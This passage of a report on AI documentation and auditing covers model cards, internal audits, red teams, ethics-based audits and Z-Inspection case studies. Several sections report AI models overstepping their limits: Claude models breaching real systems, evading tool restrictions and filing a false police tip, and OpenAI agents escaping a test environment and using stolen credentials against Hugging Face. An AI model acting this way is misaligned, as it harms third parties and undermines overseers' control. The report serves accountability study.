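A company can also publish a bad result where few people will notice it. The Fable 5 card includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which, according to Simula, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic's executive summary describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Both statements may be true, since the summary covers many kinds of behaviour, but someone who reads only the summary will miss the regression. By contrast, OpenAI's card for GPT-6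 Astra lists among its main points that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same executive summary does mention worse responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. Anthropic writes that it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) on its own website, claude.ai. A hospital that builds a patient chatbot on the model would presumably lack that fix unless it wrote similar instructions.

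Outside testing adds credibility only if readers know who did it. In the Index, five companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not. When a company does not name its evaluator, nobody can ask the evaluator what access it had or whether it agrees with the company's account of its findings.

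Documents also go out of date quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and the same must be true of a company's own card. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed how its safeguards handle requests related to building advanced AI models, and had to rewrite parts of the card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, followed on 1 September, and the August 2026 Risk Report supplements it. Free Systems' online collection *Model Cards* includes nine OpenAI cards from April 2025 to September 2026, or about one every two months. The Index assessed OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by the time the Index appeared in December 2025.

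Voluntary frameworks set no penalty for a faulty card, though false statements can create legal liability. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card twice in June. For 16 days, the executive summary gave the alignment risk (the risk from the model's misbehaviour) as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic settled on "very low". The card also described a change to how one benchmark was graded, which Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the published tests. Anthropic disclosed these fairly small errors in a changelog, but another company could replace the file without telling anyone.

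Binding law can fill some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which is the subject most companies in the Index disclosed least about.

### Who reads the documents

Knowles and Richards argue that better documents will not earn the public's trust unless an institution outside the companies examines them. They start from the position of ordinary people, who are mostly subject to AI rather than users of it. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that the ranking tool exists and, not being the vendor's customer, cannot take their business elsewhere. Ordinary people also lack the expertise to judge a model card, and there are too many AI systems for anyone to assess one by one.

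In other fields, people cope with this problem by trusting institutions. Patients rarely investigate a doctor's training, for example, because they trust the licensing system to remove bad doctors. Knowles and Richards, drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, argue that for this kind of trust an institution needs a shared language, accepted norms, and the power to enforce them. For AI, this would require agreement on what counts as evidence of fairness, what counts as a violation, and who can act against a company that commits one.

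Documents are important in this scheme, but their main readers are expert auditors. Standard documents could give auditors the facts they need to judge a system, in a form they can compare across systems. Knowles and Richards also propose a collection of past decisions about particular systems, similar to case law, so that auditors treat similar systems alike. The public would only need to see that a competent authority reads the documents and removes harmful systems.

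By this standard, internal documentation and company ethics boards are useful but insufficient, because the company keeps all the power. Knowles and Richards think explaining a system's workings to the public could reduce trust, since it implies people have to protect themselves. They also warn that companies could use documents to "whitewash" AI, much as they use terms and conditions that nobody reads. The warning is more credible because Richards works at IBM and helped develop the method for writing FactSheets.

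The argument about who can use a model card is persuasive, but the paper does not test whether people would trust AI more if such an institution existed. The argument also applies less well to the hospital, which can hire an expert, question the vendor and refuse to buy. A visible authority might win the public's trust without deserving it, for example if it approved whatever companies sent it. Knowles and Richards reply that seeking trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy. This seems too optimistic, given how companies can use seals and ethics statements.

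In Simula's review, outside experts compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and noticed that the company had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Without official powers, they could not make Anthropic supply the missing details.

### Claims that can later turn out to be false

Documents that no authority examines are still worth having. Publishing a card commits the company to a particular claim on a particular date, and somebody may later be able to show that the claim is false.

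Suppose the vendor's model card gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.85 between women and men for version 3.2 of the ranking tool. The hospital uses that version for a year, and it selects 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. The ratio is 0.6, too far below 0.85 to be plausibly due to chance, so the vendor has to explain the difference. It might reply that it tested the tool on a different kind of applicant, but that is a fair answer only if the card described those applicants.

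Old documents are useful in the same way. The Index's researchers could tell that AI21 Labs had withdrawn its energy figures because they had the company's 2024 report. Anyone relying on a card should save a copy, since the company may change or delete the original.

This only works for claims that outsiders can eventually test. The hospital can use its own hiring records, but almost nobody can test Anthropic's statements about Mythos 5. Companies also have a reason to write vaguely if they expect readers to hold them to their words. Anthropic describes its training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material, and it is hard to imagine what could prove this wrong. The hospital should ask for the ratio, the version number and a description of the test applicants before it buys the tool, while the vendor could still lose the sale.

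## Checks inside the company: self-assessment, internal audit and release review

If the hospital asks how the vendor of the ranking tool produced the figures in its model card, the vendor will usually describe checks by its own staff. These can range from a form that a developer fills in within an hour to an audit by a separate team that can delay the release. Their value depends mostly on whether someone other than its builders checks the tool, and whether anyone has to act on the findings.

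### Self-assessment lists

The simplest internal check is a list of questions that a company answers about its own system. The best-known one in Europe is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), the final version of the checklist that the EU's expert group drafted for its seven requirements. The group recommends that people from several departments, such as engineers, lawyers and managers, answer the questions together.

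One question under the fairness requirement is whether the company has a strategy or procedures to avoid unfair bias in its data and algorithm design. The vendor's engineers remove names from applications, which is a procedure, so the vendor can truthfully answer yes even if the tool selects one group at 0.6 times the rate of another. A more useful question is whether the company considered other definitions of fairness before choosing its own. A vendor that had looked only at selection rates would have to admit it or go back and look at error rates.

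ALTAI is useful for finding things a team has overlooked, but it is weak evidence for anyone else because it has no pass mark and nobody outside the team has to see the answers. A company can strengthen it with little extra work by attaching a supporting document to every "yes" and having someone from another team read the documents.

### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues' 2020 paper proposed using a company's principles to guide audits before release and set out a process for these audits. The process, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors supply some of the documents and the product team supplies others. An audit of the ranking tool might go as follows.

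**Scoping.** The auditors establish what the tool is for and which of the company's principles apply to it. They produce an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers who might be harmed and how badly. They might ask whether employers will use the ranking to reject people automatically or only to decide whose application to read first.

**Mapping.** The auditors work out who made which decisions and interview those people. They produce a map of the people involved and a record of the interviews. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists ways the system could fail, with the cause and consequence of each. For example, the tool might mark down gaps in employment because few past employees had them, and so rank mothers lower.

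During artifact collection, the auditors draw up a checklist of the documents they need, including the model card and the datasheets for the training data, and collect them from the product team. If nobody can find a datasheet for the past applications, its absence already counts as an audit finding.

**Testing.** The auditors now try the tool themselves. They might submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a two-year gap in one, and compare the rankings. They record the results in a chart that rates each risk by likelihood and severity, so that a common but trivial fault does not draw attention away from a rare and serious one.

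In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the goals the company stated at the start. They write a plan with the product team for reducing the risks, and then a summary report. They also assemble a design history file, a practice borrowed from the medical device industry, which collects the documents from every stage so that later readers can reconstruct why the company made its choices. The company may abandon the product at this point.

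The auditors write down the possible failures before they see any test results, which makes it harder to dismiss the employment gap as unimportant afterwards. SMACTR also produces a file that later outside auditors can use, if the company lets them see it.

Raji and colleagues illustrated the method with two invented projects, a screening tool for child abuse and a smile detector for photo booths, so the paper is not evidence that SMACTR finds more faults than a less formal audit. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, which makes it hard to stay objective.

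### Red teams

A red team tries to make the system fail. A team testing the medicines chatbot might misspell drug names, mix up pounds and kilograms when giving a child's weight, or pretend to be nurses to get round a refusal. These attempts can expose dangerous answers that 3,000 ordinary questions would miss. But they do not show how often patients will get those answers, because the team chose its questions to be difficult.

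A test that finds no problems is harder to interpret than one that finds some. Two pharmacists finding nothing in an afternoon is much weaker evidence than ten people finding nothing in a month with full access to the model. A useful report therefore gives the number of testers, the hours they spent, their access and the kinds of attack they tried.

Developers can also test a model without its safeguards, to learn what it could do if the safeguards failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cybersecurity tests. It also reports four cases in which such tests went wrong and Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the tests, which an outside partner had built, were misconfigured and connected to the open internet.

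### Release review and board committees

In a release review, a group of senior staff reads the findings from an audit or red team and approves the release, delays it or attaches conditions. The ranking tool's reviewers might approve the English version and hold back the Spanish one until the auditors have tested it. The review is stronger if the reviewers do not answer to the head of the product team, and if anyone who overrules them has to give reasons in writing.

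Such groups often only advise. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for internal teams and board committees.

A board committee has more authority than any internal auditor because the board can replace the chief executive. But it usually knows much less, and much of what it knows comes from the managers it oversees. A committee that hears from the internal auditors without managers present is better able to notice when a summary has left something out.

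Companies can also have one group of employees criticise another's conclusions. At Anthropic, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act harmfully on their own and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". Two other employees reviewed the report, as did METR, and the company published both reviews. Readers can therefore compare the objections of colleagues and outsiders, which is impossible when a company reports only that an internal review took place.

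### What employees say about internal checks

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025; journal version March 2026) draws on structured one-hour interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about how their employers assess AI in practice. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own professional networks. They grouped the answers by theme, starting from the EU's seven requirements, and compared each finding with earlier research. The employers ranged from a firm with 10 to 50 staff to one with more than 100,000, and all used AI in their core business.

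| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Companies rush to introduce AI without proper attention to risk | 13 |
| It is difficult to explain how models reach their results | 13 |
| Models may contain embedded bias | 12 |
| Compliance relies too much on good faith and assumptions | 11 |
| Lines of responsibility are unclear | 10 |
| Companies have to take suppliers' compliance on blind faith | 10 |
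| Companies do not test systematically for bias | 6 |
| Staff lack the time or resources to test for bias and reduce it | 6 |
| Fairness conflicts with profit | 6 |

These numbers should not be read as percentages of companies, because the sample is small and includes no machine learning engineers, who might know of tests that colleagues in marketing or customer support never hear about. The interviews are better evidence of how checks go wrong than of how often they go wrong.

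Companies often had trouble settling who was responsible for compliance. Some departments saw it as paperwork that distracted them from their main job and thought another department should do it. Compliance teams were often cut off from the people who ran the systems. Three interviewees mentioned AI councils or steering committees that brought departments together. Without such a body, a SMACTR auditor could finish the mapping stage and find that nobody was responsible for the tool's fairness.

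Lack of time seems to weaken checks even where people want to do them. McCormack and colleagues found that bias testing was typically informal and depended on an employee who happened to be interested. According to research reviewed by Verma and colleagues, developers who work on several projects at once often see documentation as time-consuming and optional, which leaves auditors with little to collect.

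Employees may also find a problem but be unable to get it fixed. A senior data analyst said staff present alternative versions of a model to senior leaders, who choose between them mainly on profit. In this case, staff found the bias but the company accepted it. Other interviewees had noticed bias but did not act, because they expected resistance or because leaders had dismissed their concerns before.

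Some interviewees described bonuses that depended on a system obtaining certification. An employee who assesses such a system has a financial reason to pass it, and interviewees thought employees could do so with minimal work or even by lying. They also complained that the compliance process was more about having documents than about their quality.

### Missing data and secretive suppliers

Interviewees were concerned that biased output from one model becomes training data for the next. Those who worked closely with models also knew that a model can infer sensitive characteristics it has not been given. The vendor of the ranking tool therefore cannot assume that removing names keeps sex or ethnicity from affecting the rankings. To check, the vendor needs to know the sex and ethnicity of at least some applicants.

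Companies often lack the demographic data they need to check whether a system treats groups fairly. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein et al., 2019), based on interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of 267, found that many teams had no data on the groups they wanted to compare. Some learned of unfair results only when customers complained. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus et al., 2021), based on interviews with 38 practitioners, reports that privacy rules and cautious legal departments discouraged companies from collecting data on characteristics such as race. Practitioners also worried about whether the categories were accurate and whether people would want to be classified.

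A vendor without data on applicants' groups might guess them from names, but wrong guesses make the groups look more alike than they are. In the earlier example, the tool selected 300 of 600 people in group A and 120 of 400 in group B, a ratio of 0.6. Suppose the vendor guesses wrongly for 20% of each group, regardless of who was selected. Its "group A" then contains 480 people from A and 80 from B. The selection rates appear to be 47% for group A and 35% for group B, a ratio of 0.75. If 30% of the guesses are wrong, the ratio appears to be 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the true ratio fails it by a wide margin. Asking applicants to state their group voluntarily avoids these errors, although those who answer may differ from those who don't.

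A vendor's internal checks are also limited if it built its tool on another company's model or bought the training data. Ten of McCormack's interviewees said companies had to trust suppliers' compliance blindly. Some thought that even visiting a supplier's premises would not establish whether it complied. They were also unsure who would be responsible if purchased data later caused a fault. An internal auditor can test how the finished tool behaves, but may be unable to find out why it behaves that way. The vendor's best chance of getting that information is probably to demand it in the contract, but a small firm buying from a large AI lab may lack the bargaining power.

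### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A lack of resources does not explain every failure of internal checks. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026 by Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, describes four kinds of behaviour that the company had not intended. Anthropic's models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach protected or paid data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

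The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police tip form to claim it might have information. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, among other things, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was probably producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone.

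Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites TechCrunch's reporting that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, or on 8 October by its own account. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Detection took 72 days, and telling the police took another nine or ten. Better monitoring would therefore have shortened the delay much more than a stricter rule on reporting.

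Outsiders did no better. The police had the tip in their records, but Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted them. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Even an officer who read it could hardly have known that an AI model had sent it during a test, whereas Anthropic had a record of what the model had done.

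A company can miss evidence in its own records, as an earlier search by Anthropic shows. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which models had broken into real systems, and found three. The AI agent it used for the search overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic's staff noticed these in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth case among them. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and Anthropic reports no further cases of similar or worse severity.

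The wider search is reassuring, but the company still used its own model to review its own models' behaviour. Planting known incidents would show how much the search misses, as with the pharmacist's grading. Preparing for an outside evaluator uncovered the fourth case before the evaluator had read anything.

After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It also built tools that, in staff tests, blocked every case in the report. Because these tests used known cases, they are little evidence of how the tools will handle new kinds of unintended action.

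Readers have to take most of the report on trust. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal but does not name the organisations involved, because it says naming them would expose weaknesses in their systems and go against their wishes. These are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account. The police case is an exception because the department published its own account, which confirms the date and that nobody acted on the tip.

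### The dismissals at OpenAI

Internal checks also depend on employees being able to report bad news. A dispute at OpenAI raises doubts about whether they can, although the public evidence does not show who is right.

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on the company's own investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

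OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose details or link the dismissals to METR.

The three researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that the reason OpenAI gave, only verbally, was how Korbak communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company objected to her accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her this access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports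 that, according to their joint letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also deny leaking to the press concerns about the company's ability to monitor its Astra model.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI might have objected to how Korbak communicated with METR because it thought the messages broke its rules on confidential information. Outsiders would need to know what the rules allowed, what Korbak sent, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct from other employees. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not discussing those dismissals publicly.

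But the dismissals could weaken internal checks even if OpenAI was justified. If employees do not know which messages crossed the line, they are safest telling evaluators as little as possible. The researchers feared that OpenAI might use the case to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors' access, and said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They addressed their letter to three of OpenAI's own bodies, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Written rules on what staff may share with an evaluator, and a right to appeal to someone outside the company, would make such disputes easier to resolve.

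### Why outsiders need more than internal checks

Internal checks are still necessary. The vendor's auditors can discover that the ranking tool penalises employment gaps while engineers are still choosing its inputs, when fixing the problem may take a day. Anthropic's staff could cut off internet access for every internal evaluation at once, which no outside evaluator had the power to do.

The problem with internal checks is that the company decides what to examine and publish, and can dismiss the employees who do the checking. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that works on overseeing AI, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure in October but told TechCrunch that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Transluce has an interest in that conclusion, but the two cases support it.

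Outsiders should also be careful about comparing companies by the number of incidents they report. Anthropic published embarrassing findings because it had searched for them, and a company that never examined its transcripts would have none to publish. A report of no incidents means little unless the company also explains what it searched, who searched it and how many planted incidents they caught.

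## Outside audits of how a company works: ethics-based auditing and Z-Inspection

A company that wants independent evidence about its internal checks can ask outsiders to examine them. The outsiders read policies and project files, interview staff, and compare what they learn with the company's stated principles. They do not have to inspect or test the model, so the company can agree to the audit without handing over its code.

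Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool requires a bias test before every release. An auditor could ask for the records of the last ten releases and interview the engineers who signed them. This would show whether the vendor follows its rule, though not necessarily whether the test is any good.

### Ethics-based auditing

The ethics-based audits that Mökander and Floridi propose, which compare conduct with stated principles, concern what a company ought to do beyond what the law requires. Such an audit can include technical work, such as reading source code, but it can also deal only with procedures and decisions. Mökander and Floridi give five criteria for doing it well:

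- Continuous: auditors keep monitoring what a system produces and document how it performs.
- Holistic: they consider the people and organisation around the system, and the available alternatives. For the ranking tool, one alternative is a tired recruiter.
- Dialectic: they work through questions and discussion, because ethics does not supply an answer sheet.
- Strategic: the audit fits the company's policies and its employees' incentives, so that doing the right thing is easy. A bonus for getting a system certified quickly would work against this.
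- Design-driven: the findings feed back into the design, so that engineers build in robustness and interpretability from the start.

These five criteria describe an audit that helps a company improve. None of them requires the company to publish the result, so an audit could meet all five without outsiders learning anything from it. Mökander and Floridi propose that governments authorise independent agencies to carry out the audits but keep the power to impose sanctions themselves. Under a voluntary framework, the company usually arranges the audit itself.

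### The AstraZeneca audit

AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees, made such arrangements in 2021. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit.

In November 2020, AstraZeneca's board published principles for the company's use of data and AI, which should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. The company then wrote a compliance document that broke each principle into more concrete commitments, such as using "robust, inclusive datasets". It also produced an online playbook for developers, created a board to review high-risk uses, and set up an internal advisory service.

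An outside professional services firm carried out the audit in the last quarter of 2021, and AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it. The firm examined the company's overall structures and processes for governing AI, then looked in depth at selected projects that developed or used AI. It interviewed decision-makers and reviewed sample documents, but did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs.

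The researchers joined weekly meetings, read working documents, and watched the auditors question staff, all online because of the pandemic. They also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some of them more than once. They took notes instead of recording, to put people at ease.

The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, equivalent to roughly three or four people working full-time. About four full-time staff had also spent 2020 and 2021 coordinating the company's work on AI governance. Mökander and Floridi describe the audit as relatively light-touch. AstraZeneca can spare this much staff time, but a vendor with 20 employees probably could not.

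One obstacle was deciding which systems the principles covered. A manager told the researchers, "We are not doing any AI projects", and described the work as large-scale analytics with long-established statistical techniques. The internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to processes that already worked. AstraZeneca settled this by listing examples. The principles did not cover an ordinary statistical test during data analysis, but they did cover an automated test that helped assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial.

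This was a sensible compromise, but it left the company without a full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. If one project in five lacked a required risk assessment, a random sample of ten would include at least one such project about 89% of the time. But if managers choose the ten, finding no missing assessments may only mean that the managers know which projects have them.

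AstraZeneca is also decentralised, and each business area had developed its own way of governing AI. Research staff, who often work with patients' data, tended to think of risks to patients. One interviewee often had to remind colleagues that AI ethics was about more than data protection. Commercial staff usually understood risk in financial or contractual terms, so the same system could seem high-risk in one part of the company and harmless in another. Mökander and Floridi recommend checking legal compliance with the same procedures across the company, and adapting the more open-ended questions about risk to each area.

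Awareness of the principles also spread slowly. The company took over six months to write them and another year to embed them, and staff in some parts of it still did not know about the compliance document when the audit took place. Auditors can find this kind of failure without technical tests.

The auditors had less success with systems from outside partners. When they asked about the training data for one system, a participant answered, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." Bringing in an outside auditor therefore does not solve the problem of secretive suppliers. Mökander and Floridi warn that if the rules are stricter for systems built in-house, companies may outsource their riskiest projects. They suggest adding ethical criteria to purchasing decisions.

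Measuring results was difficult too. The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, rather than using yes-or-no checklists. One auditor said the richest information came from listening to the answers and following up on them. But such answers are hard to compare between departments or from one year to the next. Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main purpose of metrics is to prompt ethical discussion and inform design choices. A patient or customer would also want to know whether the systems had become fairer, which the study did not try to measure.

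The participant who could not get the training data was also puzzled that the discussions covered only basic assumptions and whether the documentation was complete, saying, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi reply that people can understand a technology through its design and intended goals, and that better processes shape future systems as well as current ones. This is a good defence of the audit as a check on management, but the participant's objection would be decisive if AstraZeneca cited the audit as evidence that its models are fair.

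The audit seems to have done some good before it began. Expecting it led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to develop procedures they could show the auditors. One interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the goal.

The study is limited as evidence about AstraZeneca. The company funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, although the university administered the money and the researchers state that their work was independent. A non-disclosure agreement kept the audit firm anonymous. The audit was meant for the company's own decision-makers, and the paper describes the difficulties but does not give the auditors' overall verdict.

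### Z-Inspection, step by step

Z-Inspection is a process for assessing a particular AI system in the setting where people use it. An international group of researchers began developing it in 2018, and its members volunteer their time. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, describe three phases (set up, assess and resolve), which break down into these steps:

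1. The organisers check for conflicts of interest, assemble a team from different fields, and agree on what the assessment will cover. A team for a medical system might include doctors, engineers, lawyers, philosophers and patient representatives.
2. The team writes scenarios of use with the people responsible for the system. These set out what the system is for, who uses it or is affected by it, what each of them expects, and what happens at each stage.
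3. Team members identify ethical, technical and legal issues and describe them in their own words. They also look for tensions, where pursuing one value may damage another, with the help of a catalogue of common ones such as accuracy against fairness.
4. They map each issue to the EU guidelines' four ethical principles and seven requirements, so that a cardiologist and a lawyer can see whether they are worried about the same thing.
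5. They check the claims made about the system against evidence, and revise the list of issues if necessary.
6. They make recommendations and, where needed, arrange for someone to monitor the system over time.

Zicari and colleagues found it easy to think of issues but hard to stop, and say that without the mapping they would have discussed them endlessly. Having everyone fill in a short form and choose from a fixed list forced them to agree, though they admit that this sacrificed some ethical nuance.

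### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Zicari and colleagues assessed a system that listens to calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and alerts the dispatcher when it detects signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of these cases, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with every minute without resuscitation. The software transcribes each call and looks for patterns in the questions and answers. If a caller says that the patient is unconscious and has blue lips, for example, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher can act on it or ignore it.

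The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) reported that Corti's software could spot 95% of cardiac arrests, compared with about 73% for dispatchers. A later randomised trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), found a smaller advantage, with the software detecting 85.0% of arrests and dispatchers 77.5%. But when the software raised an alert, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests if they saw the alert and 90.5% if the researchers hid it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it cannot rule out a smaller benefit.

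The emergency service had started using the system in autumn 2020, before the trial results appeared. The assessment team, about 30 people at this stage, held workshops with the project's leaders and then split into four groups covering ethics; law and health care; health care alone; and machine learning. The groups worked separately so that no single view would dominate. The team kept the vendor out to avoid a conflict of interest and signed no non-disclosure agreement with it, so the model remained a black box. But the team obtained anonymised data from the trial and reproduced the results.

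The groups combined their findings into a list of ten issues, including these:

| Issue | EU requirement | What the team noted |
|---|---|---|
| It is unclear whether the system advises or controls the dispatcher | Human agency and oversight | Dispatchers do not know the criteria behind an alert |
| The training data may not cover enough kinds of speech | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system reportedly missed more arrests when callers had a heavy dialect or did not speak Danish |
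| False alarms may harm other patients | Technical robustness and safety | Fewer than one alert in five was correct |
| The benefit of the system is unclear | Societal and environmental well-being | Alerts did not significantly improve recognition |
| It is unclear whether the system is a medical device | Technical robustness and safety | It had no European certification as one |

The team also asked whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. Human control is one of the EU requirements, but if the software detects more arrests than dispatchers do, letting them overrule it may lead to more deaths. According to Blomberg and colleagues, if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but the service would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances. That is about 28 for each additional arrest recognised, and some of those ambulances might have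 been needed elsewhere.

Zicari and colleagues made five preliminary recommendations:

- help dispatchers understand individual alerts, for example by showing which words contributed most;
- make the training data more representative, or tell dispatchers when not to rely on the system;
- involve potential patients and callers in redesigning it;
- study how the dispatchers' questions affect its accuracy;
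- ask the authorities whether it needs certification as a medical device.

These are useful, and the team probably noticed more than people from any one profession would have. But the list does not rank the issues. One of its ten items, under societal well-being, is the possibility that the system does not help dispatchers. That possibility should probably determine whether the service keeps using the system, and the most important evidence for it came from the trial, not the team's discussions.

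Some of the findings also needed more checking. The paper reports that dispatchers helped design the alert in several workshops, but one of the ten issues includes the statement that they "were not involved in the system design". The team classified eight of its nine tensions as true dilemmas, meaning they would arise for any AI system applied to the same problem. One of the eight was between fairness and accuracy, but more representative training data might improve both. Zicari and colleagues left verifying the claims, the fifth step above, to a later paper. DataEthics.eu's *How to use the EU's Trustworthy AI guidelines in practice* rightly describes the assessment as neither a certification nor a green light.

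### Procedures and their effects

An audit of procedures can establish that a rule exists, that staff know about it, and that they followed it in the cases the auditor examined. Each requires different evidence. A policy document is enough to show that AstraZeneca has a board for high-risk uses, but to find out whether the board works, an auditor has to check which projects reached it and what it decided. If the board approved every project without changes, the auditor should ask why.

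Mökander and Floridi say that audits without technical elements are "fundamentally unable" to verify the effects that self-learning systems may have over time. The ranking tool might learn from each month's hiring decisions and gradually copy a new manager's prejudices, even though its developers followed every rule before release. A system that never changes can also have unexpected effects, because people may not use it as its designers intended. The Copenhagen software performed about as well in the trial as it had on old recordings, but the dispatchers often did not act on its alerts, a problem that good development records would not have revealed.

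Procedures can still offer some protection when a system changes. If the vendor promises to calculate selection rates every month and withdraw the ranking tool when the ratio falls below 0.8, an auditor can check whether it has kept that promise. This gives the hospital some reason for confidence in next year's version, which a single test of today's version cannot. But the monthly calculations have to be correct, so somebody must check the numbers as well as the paperwork. One option is continuous auditing, which Mökander describes as software that checks a system against norms and standards in nearly real time. That requires regular access to the system, and avoiding the need for such access is one of the main attractions of auditing procedures.

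### Collaboration and independence

Auditors who work closely with a company learn things that a hostile outsider would not. At AstraZeneca, the most productive moments came when its experts and the auditors discussed how to measure the properties of particular models. Employees are also more likely to admit a problem to someone who will help them fix it.

A company may shape the result of its own audit. AstraZeneca's business areas helped choose the projects, and the audit was for internal use. Z-Inspection avoids some of these problems because its experts are unpaid and publish their findings, but it has others. Zicari and colleagues call the Copenhagen assessment a self-assessment, which independent experts carried out jointly with the system's owner. Blomberg, who led both the trial and the development project at the emergency service, is one of the paper's authors. The owner's involvement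 gave the team much of its information, but it also meant the assessment was not strictly a third-party check.

A company can reasonably explain its systems, correct factual errors and help plan improvements, but it should not choose the sample or decide which findings to publish. Even with these limits, it may ignore the recommendations, as Zicari and colleagues acknowledge. They add that organisations which volunteer for an assessment tend to be open to advice. If so, it is hard to predict from volunteers how a reluctant company would behave.

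Recent work with Z-Inspection has become more collaborative. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) suggests using such assessments to prepare for the Act's administrative requirements. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) applied the process to a prototype from Seoul National University that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. They combined the process with a human rights assessment method from the Council of Europe, and found that the tool was not yet ready for clinical use. Its developers had not made clear which medical decisions it should support, and nobody had tested whether it helped doctors explain the risk to patients. It also relied on Korean and Japanese data, so the assessment team wanted it to warn users when the data did not cover a patient's ancestry.

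The developers can act on these findings while changes are still easy to make, which was no longer true in Copenhagen. But five of the paper's 16 authors, including the project leader, belong to the graduate school that created the tool. A hospital considering the tool could use the paper as a list of questions for the developers, and should ask someone else to check the answers.

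## Certification, and who vouches for the auditor

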